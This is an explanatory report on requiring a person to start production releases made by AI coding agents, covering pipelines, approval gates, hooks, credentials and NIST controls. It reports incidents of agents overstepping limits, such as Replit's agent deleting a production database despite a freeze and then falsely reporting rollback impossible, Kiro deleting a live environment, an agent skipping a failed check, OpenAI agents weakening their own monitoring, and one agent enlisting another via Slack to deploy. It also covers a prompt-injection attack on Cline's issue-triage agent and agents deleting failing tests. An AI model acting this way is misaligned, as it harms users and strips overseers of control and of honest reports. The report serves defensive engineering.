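# Requiring a person to start production releases made by software agents

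## How a code change reaches production, and where a person can start it

Software teams keep the *production* system, the copy of a program that real users and real data depend on, separate from the copies developers work on. Putting a new version into production is a step with its own tools, permissions and rules. Until recently, people wrote the changes that reached this step. Now AI coding *agents*, which carry out multi-step software work by running commands and calling tools with little or no human input at each step, can write a change, test it and add it to the shared code. Many organisations allow this but keep a rule, the *human trigger*, that production deployment begins only when a person takes a deliberate action.

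The rule's practical effect depends on the route a change takes to production. Suppose a shop's checkout page adds the wrong delivery charge, and someone asks an agent to fix it.

### From an edit to a live page

On the shortest route, a software agent edits files directly on the live server, so customers are exposed to the code as it is written and nobody can decide whether to release it. *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline* (Caimito Agile Life, 2026), by the consultant Stephan Schwab, gives the hypothetical example of a shop owner whose assistant works this way. A change to delivery charges updates one part of the application while another part still expects the old format. A customer who reaches the checkout halfway through the edit can see the basket but cannot complete the order. The owner reloads the home page, which works, and the fault is discovered only when a colleague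 tries to make a real purchase. Schwab recommends giving every release an identity, made up of a recorded version of the source and one package that stays the same from the tests to the live server.

In a team with an established process, the agent edits files on a *branch*, a separate version of the code where its mistakes don't affect customers. It then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add its changes to the shared code after review and checks.

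The change now enters the *pipeline*, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys it. Jez Humble, co-author of the standard book on the subject, describes the usual order in *Patterns*. The first stage creates a package and runs quick tests on it within a few minutes. If those pass, a broader set of tests starts, and versions that pass everything can go to further stages, including production, on demand. The team builds the package only once, so that production receives the same package that was tested. A *gate* is any check, run by a program or a person, that a change must pass before it moves on. For the checkout fix, a useful gate would place a trial order and compare the delivery charge with the correct one.

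A person may have to act even at this early point. When GitHub's agent, Copilot, pushes a change to a pull request, the automated workflows don't run by default until someone clicks a button. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project because workflows may have access to tokens and secrets that bad code could misuse. Waiting for the click delays the test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the wait. The click starts the tests but doesn't affect whether the change reaches customers.

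The change then needs approval. Teams usually enforce this through *branch protection*, rules on a code-hosting platform that block a merge until it has the required approvals and has passed its checks. These rules are based on *separation of duties*, the principle that whoever makes a change should not be the only one who authorises it. GitHub extends the principle to people who delegate. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Copilot did the work for someone, that person's approval does not count as one of the required approvals, so somebody else must approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature that lets Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number, so the other approver no longer has to be human. The feature is still in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

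Then a person or a program *merges* the pull request, which means adding the change to the shared code, usually a branch called main. The new version goes to *staging*, a test copy of the system that resembles production as closely as the team can manage. Some hosting services provide a test copy before the merge. Vercel, which hosts web applications, creates a preview for each pull request, and Railway, a similar service, creates a temporary environment and deletes it after the merge. The shop owner could open such a preview and try an order before the change reaches her customers.

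To *deploy* is to install a version on the production system. This requires a *production credential*, a key, token or login that gives its holder the power to change production. In Schwab's simple version, a small shop installs the new package on the server while the old one keeps running. It sends customers' requests to the new one only after a short test confirms that the package works and can connect to whatever it depends on.

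To *release* a change is to expose it to users. This often happens at the same time as deployment, but it can happen later. A *feature flag* is a setting that switches installed code on or off for some or all users. With one, the corrected checkout could sit on the production system for a week before any customer saw it. A team can also choose a *gradual rollout*, exposing the new version to a small share of users or machines and widening that share only if measurements stay acceptable. *Continuous Delivery* (Fowler, 2013) describes a retailer that deployed a new online system first to its employees, then to a group of invited premium customers, and finally to everyone. Starting small limits the *blast radius*, which is how much damage a single wrong action could do. If orders begin to fail, a *rollback* returns production to an earlier version.

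### Delivery on demand or deployment by default

Teams differ most in how they run the last part of this path. Under *continuous delivery*, every change is ready to go live and a person decides when to release it, while under *continuous deployment* every change that passes the checks goes live automatically.

Continuous delivery and continuous deployment are easily confused, and Humble (2010), in *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment*, explained why he and Farley used separate terms. A team can deploy continuously to a test environment without releasing anything to customers, so he thought "continuous release" a more accurate name for continuous deployment, the fully automatic practice. Continuous delivery requires nearly as much engineering, because any build must be fit to go to users within seconds or minutes at the touch of a button. A team has achieved it when it could switch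 to continuous deployment if it wanted to. DORA's *Continuous delivery*, from a research programme on software delivery, still describes the two as commonly conflated. It adds that continuous deployment works well for web services but not for firmware or mobile apps, whereas continuous delivery applies to all of these and to highly regulated settings.

The button that starts a release is older than coding agents, and its original purpose was commercial. Humble accepted that a company might hold back a good build, for example because the software depended on a hardware change or because supporting many released versions at once cost too much, but he insisted that the reasons be business reasons. The tests had already established that the build was fit to release, so the person at the button decided only when to release it.

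Current advice on agents gives that person more responsibility. SSW, a software consultancy, says a human reviewer should assess the changes before a production deployment and stop a release that has known issues. To judge the software, the reviewer needs time and information that they wouldn't need to choose a launch date.

### When the merge is the deployment

On some platforms, merging a change also deploys it. Vercel creates a production deployment each time someone merges into the production branch, which is main by default. Railway's guide describes the same arrangement, with an option to hold the deployment until automated tests pass. That option doesn't require a person's approval. On either service, an agent that merges the checkout fix also deploys it to production, so agents can't follow a company policy that they "may merge but not deploy."

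A team can separate the merge from the release again, and move the human step to the release. Vercel's *Promoting Deployments* describes a setting that stops new builds from taking over the live web address. A merge then produces a "staged" build, which serves no visitors on that address until someone promotes it. Promotion is immediate because it needs no rebuild. But Vercel also offers promotion as a typed command, which an agent with the right credential could run as easily as a person, so the team needs other controls to stop agents from promoting builds.

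A separate production branch can serve a similar purpose. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Its developers merge everyday work into main, and a push to a separate branch named production deploys automatically. Of the 786 pull requests that the team merged between July and October 2026, 772 went into main and five into production. The team could therefore place the *deploy boundary*, the point that an agent may not cross without a human decision, at merging into production, which it did five times in twelve weeks. However, agent sessions using the technical lead's account issued most of the team's merges in the last weeks of that period, so this boundary would be only as strong as the rules about who may merge.

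### What the rule requires

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, its guide to the software development lifecycle (SDLC) for software teams, that the agent "may act up to the production gate and cannot pass it." The agent deploys freely in the development environment. For production, it prepares the release and a named release manager authorises it. In staging, the agent's freedom is somewhere between the two.

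Under this rule, the agent may write the checkout fix, test it, open the pull request, answer the reviewers' comments, build the package and install it on a test system. A person must start the installation on production, after which automation can do the rest. In this basic form, the rule does not require that person to have read the code. It also does not require a person to be involved in the merge, unless the merge itself deploys the change.

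An agent can also release code to users without deploying it. For example, it can turn on a feature flag for code that someone installed earlier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the actions that an automatic reviewer in Claude Code blocks by default. Besides production deploys, they include several of these indirect routes: merging a pull request that no human has approved, switching a production feature flag, and posting a comment to make another program deploy. SSW names two more that a deployment gate does not cover, publishing a software package and merging into a release branch. An organisation that wants to prevent agents from exposing users to new code on their own has to restrict each of these separately.

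Anthropic's playbook allows an agent to start a rehearsed rollback, using approval people gave in advance, when errors rise sharply after a deployment. Read literally, a rule that "a person must start every production change" would forbid this and leave customers with a broken checkout until someone woke up. The rule makes better sense if it applies only to releasing new versions.

### Three approvals under one name

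"Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves the commands an agent runs, approves a merge, or starts a deployment. Microsoft's training unit *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* covers all three under that heading. These are separate decisions, and a team can require a person for any one of them without requiring it for the others.

Command approval covers what the agent does while it works. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works by default inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex asks before it edits files outside its workspace or uses the network. A developer who approves every request during the checkout fix has agreed to some edits and test runs, but she has not judged the finished change or decided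 that customers should get it today.

She may not receive many requests, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March in which a second model reviews actions in her place. The mode became generally available in July and is now the default on Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise accounts still start in Manual. OpenAI also offers an option to send eligible requests to a reviewer agent.

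In merge approval, a reviewer decides whether a change should join the shared code. The reviewer sees the whole change, unlike the person answering command prompts. But a merged change may wait days for deployment and go out with others, so a reviewer who approved the checkout fix on Monday may not have considered the combination that goes live on Thursday.

A deployment approval applies to a particular version at a particular moment. GitHub ties the deployment job to a protected *environment*. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and the job waits until one of them approves. Until then, it cannot read the environment's secrets, which may include the production credential. This approval comes closest to the human trigger in its strict sense. However, GitHub also allows custom rules under which outside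 services approve deployments automatically, so an approved deployment, like an approved merge or command, is evidence of a person's decision only if the team's rules require one.

### How common the rule is in current guidance

The large vendors recommend some form of human control over production releases. Microsoft advises teams to keep people involved in merges, deployments and access to secrets, and to automate routine analysis and checks. It says production approvals should be explicit, auditable and made by people in accountable roles, because agents are not responsible for outcomes. In its playbook, Anthropic asks engineering leaders to list the human approvals that must remain after the move to agents, such as release authorisation, and to enforce each one in software. SSW recommends the same split on a smaller scale, in which the agent prepares the release and a person controls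 approval of the production deployment.

There is less evidence from outside the vendors. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examined research prototypes and the public documentation of industrial platforms, including products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. On these platforms, agents proposed changes and people decided whether to merge them. No agent in the systems examined could change deployment policies, approval gates or rollback thresholds without human approval. The researchers chose representative examples rather than surveying systematically, and they warn that vendors' documentation may be incomplete or shaped by marketing.

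Their finding is also mainly about merges, and it dates from May 2026, before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count. Barnes and colleagues found that researchers have gathered data on how agents contribute code, but not on how organisations govern production releases. The guidance therefore shows what vendors and consultants advise, but gives no figure for how many teams have a person start each release.

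## Why organisations want a person to start the release

Vendors recommend human control over production mainly because instructions and tests do not reliably stop agents from taking dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four possible causes of such actions. The agent may be overeager and pursue the user's goal by means the user would not approve. It may misjudge what its action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that it reads, an attack called *prompt injection*. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not see this in practice but tested every model for it.

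Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. Requiring a person to start each production deployment stops an agent from starting one itself, whatever led it to try, so nobody has to work out the cause first. But damage can also reach production without a deployment, and the person may approve a harmful release.

Having a person start the release matters more as agents work for longer without supervision. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming and defined six levels of autonomy by what the agent can do and what a person still approves. At level 3, the person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits a change by itself and the person approves only the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems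 before anyone has checked it. Jha and colleagues found that risk rises with the authority an agent holds, and that most defences rely on a model's judgement. Withholding the production credential from the agent appeals to organisations in large part because it doesn't rely on that judgement.

### A mistake that passed the tests

Suppose the agent fixing the shop's delivery charge misreads the price list and concludes that deliveries to islands are charged at the mainland rate. It writes both the calculation and its test using that rate. The test passes, as do the other checks in the pipeline. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that tests give "no independent assurance" when the same agent wrote them and the code. It adds that agents sometimes get a change through by deleting a failing test or weakening what it checks.

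Requiring a person to start the release prevents this mistake only if that person knows something the tests don't cover. A shop owner who opens the preview and places an order to an island address will notice the wrong charge. An engineer who starts the release after seeing only that the tests passed will miss it, because the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. She can still choose to release on a weekday morning, when her colleagues are there to deal with complaints, so the fault does less damage than it would overnight.

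Security faults are especially likely to be missed, because a program can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications that people had built largely by describing them to an AI system, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. They also cite earlier research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security. Developers who feel that confident are unlikely to hold back a release.

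In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, estimated that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review was the norm at the company when those bugs reached users, so reviewers had presumably missed many of them. A person who starts the release after both kinds of review has little chance of finding the remaining bugs just by rereading the code.

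Public accounts of agent-written code that passed its tests and then broke a live system are hard to find. A case at Amazon comes close, but it involved an agent's advice rather than its code. After outages on its retail site, the company said that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's explanation that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already between the agent and the live system, and the error got through because that person believed the agent. Asking the same engineer to confirm again would probably have changed nothing, but a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have stopped the error. Amazon denied reports that it had responded with new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

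### An agent that goes beyond its task

An agent can also understand its goal correctly and still take a step nobody wanted. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from the shared repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted *migrations*, changes to the structure of stored data, on a production database. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

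A human trigger would stop that repeated deploy command, because the agent couldn't start a deployment with or without the check. It wouldn't stop the migration, which needs a database connection but no deployment. The same is true of the well-known accident in which Replit's agent deleted a production database. To protect itself against overeager agents, an organisation therefore has to both require a person to start the release and keep production credentials away from the agents.

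An agent's credentials can determine whether it needs a person's approval. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Gizmodo reported that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had the permissions of an engineer with broader access than lower-ranking staff and went ahead without approval.

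Amazon denied that AI was at fault and called the outage a matter of access control. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error" and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Even if that is right, the agent's permissions let it skip an existing approval step. If the agent had been unable to act until a person started the change, that person would have had a good chance of preventing the outage, because a proposal to delete a live environment is far easier to judge than several hundred lines of new code.

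An organisation could leave that judgement to a second model. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer for Claude Code on 52 real overeager actions, and the reviewer let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The sample is small and newer models may do better. Anthropic advised against using the feature to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

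ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Testing a model before giving people access to it does not catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A control on the deployment itself is useful because it does not require anyone to have predicted the failure.

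### Hostile text that reaches a release

An agent that reads text written by strangers may follow instructions in it. On a public code-hosting site, anyone can open an *issue* (a report of a fault or a request for a change) and put instructions there. OWASP warns that attackers can also hide instructions in review comments, documentation, error messages and the release notes of other people's packages. If an issue about delivery charges contains hidden instructions, the shop's agent may follow them and add something to the checkout that nobody at the shop wanted.

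If an attack's unwanted addition goes through the normal release process, the attack can't succeed until an employee starts the release. This gives the organisation time and a last chance to refuse. But the employee still has to notice the addition, and OWASP warns that reviewers tend to focus on the change they asked for and miss edits to other files.

The software company Cline makes a coding agent, including a command-line version that developers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline also used an AI agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that an unknown actor reportedly exploited the issue-sorting agent through prompt injection and obtained credentials for publishing Cline's package. On 17 February 2026, someone used those credentials to publish an unauthorised version.

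Developers who installed the unauthorised version, cline@2.3.0, also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The version was published at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, according to GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated seven minutes later. In those eight hours, developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The harm appears to have been small. OpenClaw is not malicious, the rest of the package worked as before, and Cline found no evidence that users' data had leaked. Cline also said the attack never affected its code editor extensions. But the intruder could have used the same credentials to publish something much more harmful.

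An approval button in Cline's release pipeline would not have prevented the unauthorised release, because the intruder published it by hand from a user account. StepSecurity, a security company that monitors npm, found that Cline's legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline and carried a cryptographic record of their origin, which the unauthorised version lacked. Cline would have been better protected if the pipeline had been the only way to publish and had waited for an authorised person's approval. Cline has since done the first part by revoking the stolen token and switching its releases to an identity that GitHub's automation provides.

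### One agent asking another

An agent that can't deploy may be able to ask a more powerful agent to do it. Clinton describes a case at Anthropic that involved no attacker and no hostile text.

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an agent running on the company's model, Claude, reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes an incident report. It sometimes also writes a fix, but it cannot deploy it. The agent has a dedicated account that can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. Any fix has to go through a separate system of agents and human reviewers. Anthropic separates the agents so that they can check one another and so that a mistake by one does limited damage.

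After a model upgrade, the incident-response agent did something new on its own initiative. It used Slack, the company's messaging service, to find another instance of Claude that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt, as Anthropic had designed it to.

The agent stayed within its three permissions. Anthropic allowed it to post in company channels, and it posted a message. But the instance that received the message had other permissions, so together they could do what the first agent could not do alone. Clinton writes that he learned "the hard way" that when a company limits what an agent can do, it has to count the other agents within that agent's reach. He advises drawing the boundary "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions" or anyone's beliefs about what a model can do. The upgrade shows why such beliefs are a poor guide,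 since Clinton mentions no change to the agent's permissions, only a new model that used them in a way the company had not expected.

For releases, this lesson means that a team should control who can start a deployment rather than restrict a particular agent. If Anthropic had only forbidden the incident-response agent to deploy, the rule would not have covered the second agent. If only a named person can start a production deployment, it doesn't matter which agent asks or how many others have passed the request along. The team also has to keep production credentials away from every agent in the chain, since an agent with one could deploy without asking anybody.

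Agents are easy to enlist partly because of how they receive instructions. When an agent in Claude Code hands part of its work to a *subagent*, the instruction appears where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic explains that the task then looks fully authorised, even if the user never wanted it. Claude Code therefore has a model review the task when it is delegated, while that model can still compare it with what the user asked for. OWASP similarly recommends that developers treat one agent's output as untrusted input when they pass it to another.

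The case is good evidence that a human gate can catch this kind of failure. It is weaker evidence for requiring a person to start the release, because Clinton does not describe the gate as a deployment step, and the reviewer may have been looking at a proposed merge. He also does not report whether the fix was correct. If it was, the gate prevented an unauthorised release but not a fault. The account comes from the company and covers only one attempt, which it caught, so it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

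Anthropic has since let its agents talk to one another routinely on Slack, in the same channels that people use, and it logs each message in its security monitoring system.

### Someone to answer for the release

Organisations would have a reason to involve a person even if agents rarely failed, because somebody has to answer for the result. OWASP advises giving every AI-generated change a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. Microsoft's advice on production approvals is based on the same idea.

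Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a user whose permissions were broader than expected. Engineers who may be blamed for an agent's action have good reason to want a say before it happens. Requiring a person to start the release gives them that say, and it gives the organisation a record of who released which version and when.

Such a record can be misleading. An engineer who starts forty releases a day may be formally responsible for all of them without having examined any. At Bashi AI, agents worked through the technical lead's account, so his name on a merge did not show that he had made the decision.

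Anthropic accepts a looser form of accountability in parts of its code. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and an internal version of its Claude Tag agent performs more than half of the merges. Clinton says that entire codebases still have strict human approval. Elsewhere, agents may review and merge changes. The company logs the reasoning behind every approval, and people examine a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. These people are accountable for how well the system approves changes, but a given change may be merged without a person approving it first. OWASP's guidance does not allow this, because it requires a developer's explicit approval before every merge of AI-generated code and rejects an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute.

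### What the rules require

Many organisations must require some form of approval because regulators, customers or auditors expect them to follow a written standard. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which US federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. Four of its controls deal directly with who may change a production system.

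| NIST control | Wording | Does it require a second person? |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | "Review proposed configuration-controlled changes to the system and approve or disapprove such changes" | No. The organisation must approve changes, but the author and the approver need not be different people. |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | "enforce physical and logical access restrictions associated with changes to the system" | No. It limits who can make changes. |
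| AC-5, separation of duties | "Define system access authorizations to support separation of duties" | Yes, for the duties that the organisation has decided to separate. |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization | "Enforce dual authorization for implementing changes to" the components that the organisation selects | Yes. Two qualified people must approve and implement the change. |

CM-5 comes closest to requiring a person to start the release. In its discussion of the control, NIST says that organisations let only "qualified and authorized individuals" access systems to initiate changes. If "individuals" means people, an agent with its own production credential does not qualify. However, the phrase is in the discussion and not in the requirement, which an organisation could arguably meet by restricting and documenting an agent's access.

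CM-3 covers approval. An optional addition, CM-3(1), requires an automated mechanism, much like GitHub's protected environments, to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received". The organisation decides which types of change fall under CM-3 and who may approve them. A small team could therefore comply while the same engineer writes, approves and releases a change, unless it has listed those duties for separation under AC-5.

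NIST sorts its controls into low, moderate and high baselines by how much harm a system's failure could do. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* lists CM-5 in all three, and its *Configuration Change Control* lists CM-3 in the moderate and high baselines. Dual authorization, the two-person rule, is in none of them according to the list at myctrl.tools, so it is optional even for a high-impact system. It is also more demanding than a human trigger. The two people must have the expertise to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

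NIST explains that separating duties, as AC-5 requires, reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Someone who wants to misuse a system has to persuade a colleague to take part, and the colleague has reasons to refuse, such as their job and reputation. Anthropic's incident-response agent only had to send a message. Dividing duties between two agents may therefore be weaker than dividing them between two employees, even if each agent has its own account and permissions.

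Private companies more often have to satisfy SOC 2, an audit framework for service providers, or PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. SOC 2's criterion CC8.1 covers the authorisation, testing, approval and implementation of changes but does not specify a second person. Auditors look at the controls a company has set for itself, so a company that has promised a second approver must show that it used one. Version 4 of PCI DSS goes further by requiring a company that manually reviews its own software before release to use a reviewer other than the author and to separate roles between production and earlier environments. Neither standard requires a person to start a deployment.

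The wording of CM-3 leaves unclear whether an approval from an AI system such as GitHub's Copilot would count if the organisation had designated it as an approver. Dual authorization more clearly requires people, since NIST describes the approvers as two individuals who are accountable for the change.

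## How the approval is enforced

A written policy that a person must approve each release does not stop an agent that can deploy without asking. Organisations enforce the policy in up to four places, which differ in what an agent would need in order to deploy without approval.

| Where the rule is | How it prevents a release | What an agent would need to release without approval |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The model reads the rule and follows it | Nothing more than to misread or disregard the rule |
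| A hook in the agent's own software | A script checks each action before it runs | A route that the script does not cover, or a way to change or disable the script |
| A rule in the pipeline | The deployment job waits for a reviewer | A reviewer's or administrator's login, or a route that avoids the pipeline |
| Production credentials the agent never holds | The production system rejects the agent's requests | A credential that someone left within reach, or a person or program willing to use theirs |

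*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review, explains why the instruction is the weakest of these mechanisms. The damage an agent can do depends on its credentials, network connections and tools, and a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them. On how to contain agents, Jarmak found only incident reports and accounts from single organisations, and no controlled comparison of methods. The order in the table is therefore based on how each mechanism works and on a small number of accidents.

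### A code freeze expressed in words

In the best-known failure of a written rule, an agent on Replit, a service that builds and hosts applications from plain-language descriptions, deleted a user's production database in July 2025. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, who spent nine days building an app there. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which follows his public posts, reports that on 18 July, before the deletion, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

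Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to production. The freeze consisted only of messages to the agent, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. According to SaaStr, the messages included eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is unclear how many concerned the freeze, because The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about them just after describing a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people.

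The agent had a live connection to the production database. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and real customer data, which SaaStr had not realised. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked and had violated an instruction to wait for human approval. This reply is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model produced the explanation only after Lemkin asked.

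The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and on 19 July he reported it had worked. SaaStr treats the false statement as part of an attempt at concealment and says it nearly prevented the recovery. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which suggests it didn't know a rollback was possible. Either way, Lemkin needed a way to check his backups that didn't depend on the agent's answer.

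He tried to freeze the code again on 20 July, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds of his first request that day. Replit soon announced separate development and production databases, with the agent confined to the development one by default. It also promised a simpler restore function and a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The separate databases would have protected the records whether or not the agent obeyed. Replit now creates a production database automatically when a user publishes an app that has data, but users with older development databases must turn this on themselves.

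### A hook that runs before the agent acts

A *hook* is a script that the agent's software runs before the agent takes an action. It runs even if the model fails to apply the approval rule. In Claude Code, a hook can allow the action, block it, or pause it until the person running the session confirms.

Anthropic's playbook gives the example of an insurer's customer portal. Each environment has its own tool, named "release", which the agent calls to deploy. The hook allows every release to the development environment. For staging, it asks the person in the session to confirm, unless the release comes from the pipeline on the main branch, where the approved merge serves as the approval. For production, the agent has to supply the version's identifier and a change ticket number. The hook looks up the ticket in the company's records and allows the release only if someone has approved that ticket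 for that exact version.

An agent that tries to release to production without a ticket receives a message telling it to open one, wait for the release manager's approval, and try again with the ticket number. The explanation helps because an agent that meets an unexplained obstacle may look for a way around it, as one did in Anthropic's log when it reran a deployment with the failed check switched off. The ticket requirement works only if the agent cannot edit the ticket records. Otherwise, it could approve its own release.

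A company also has to protect the hook. If the hook is in the project's settings, an engineer can switch it off in their own local settings. Anthropic therefore recommends putting essential hooks in managed settings, which an IT administrator controls, and keeping the script in a folder that only administrators can change. If the script were among the project's files, an engineer could edit it to allow every release, and an agent with permission to edit those files presumably could too.

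### A deployment job that waits for a reviewer

A rule in the pipeline runs away from the agent's machine, so editing local settings doesn't affect it. Suppose the shop with the faulty delivery charge keeps its code on GitHub. Its pipeline includes a job that installs new versions on the live server, and the job refers to a protected environment named "production". An administrator has listed the owner and a senior developer as reviewers and has stored the production credential among the environment's secrets. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes what happens after someone merges the agent's fix:

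1. The pipeline builds and tests the new version, then reaches the deployment job. The job pauses, and it cannot read the production credential.
2. GitHub notifies the reviewers. The owner opens the run, clicks "Review deployments" and selects the production environment. She can leave a comment.
3. She clicks "Approve and deploy". Once any other protection rules have also passed, the job starts and gains access to the environment's secrets.
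4. The job uses the credential to install the new version on the live server.

If she clicks "Reject" instead, the workflow fails. According to an older edition of GitHub's instructions, the job fails after 30 days if nobody responds.

Reviewers need only read access to the code, so the shop owner can approve releases without being able to change the software.

By default, a reviewer may approve a deployment that they started. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent this, but an administrator has to turn it on for each environment. With the option on, the owner has to approve any run that the senior developer starts. Someone who works alone can't use the option without finding a second reviewer.

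Administrators can override the approval requirement, a power GitHub (2023) introduced as "break glass". An administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environments, enters a reason and confirms. The power is on by default, but an organisation can disable it for a particular environment. If the organisation leaves it on, either a reviewer or an administrator must start the deployment.

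On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories. A business that keeps its code private needs the Enterprise plan, which it may not be able to afford, or has to enforce human approval some other way.

### What an approval should cover

An approval should name the exact version to be released, so that any later edit needs a fresh approval. If the owner approves "the checkout release" at ten o'clock and the agent pushes another edit five minutes later, that edit can reach customers without anyone's consent. Jarmak applies the same principle to tests, whose results are valid only for the version on which they ran. The deployment script also has to install the exact version the owner approved, because a script that fetches "the latest package" when it starts may install a newer one.

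An approval should also expire, because the system around the approved version can change. A version that worked with the database on Monday may fail on Thursday if another team has since changed the structure of the data. Jarmak recommends that permission to change production cover one operation and end when that operation is complete. GitHub's 30-day limit applies to requests that nobody has answered, not to approvals already given.

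Checking the approval again at the moment of installation catches changes that happened after the person decided. Jarmak borrows a technique from distributed computing called *fencing*. The system increases a number each time a task passes from one worker to another, and the protected target accepts only requests that carry the current number. For example, an agent might stall while deploying an approved version, and a second agent might take over and deploy a later one. Without fencing, if the first agent resumed, it would put the old version back with a genuine approval. The production server has to make this check because the stalled agent cannot detect that another has replaced it.

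Finally, the action should stop if any part of the approval system is missing. A gate that lets actions through when one of its components breaks is said to *fail open*. Jarmak built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for a person, but she reports that scripts could bypass the approval step when components were missing. The queue also built commands without validating them, so the command that ran was less certain to match the proposal the person had reviewed. In another of her systems, a hook was supposed to prevent an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault, but the hook stopped enforcing this rule when a program it needed was missing. Two cases from one engineer don't show how often gates fail this way, but in both cases the gate was installed and appeared to be working.

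Anthropic's example hook blocks the release when the same kinds of fault occur: the script can't start, takes too long, lacks a program it depends on, or encounters a release tool it doesn't recognise. But on Windows, the script can't start outside the built-in Linux system, so the hook blocks every release there, including harmless ones to development.

A team can test its gate by deliberately breaking it. Jarmak advises removing one component at a time in an isolated environment, then trying approvals, rejections, timeouts, expired approvals and alternative routes. A rejected action must fail by every route. The test has to be kept away from production because the rejected action will run if the gate fails open.

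A gate that allows no exceptions can cause harm, for example when it delays the repair of a checkout that is losing orders. Jarmak therefore recommends an emergency exception that records who used it, why, how far it extended and what evidence they had. She warns that without such a record, a gate becomes optional whenever people are under pressure. GitHub's administrator override partly meets this recommendation, since it requires a written reason.

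### Credentials within the agent's reach

Two accidents in 2026 resembled Lemkin's, although the agents obtained their access in different ways.

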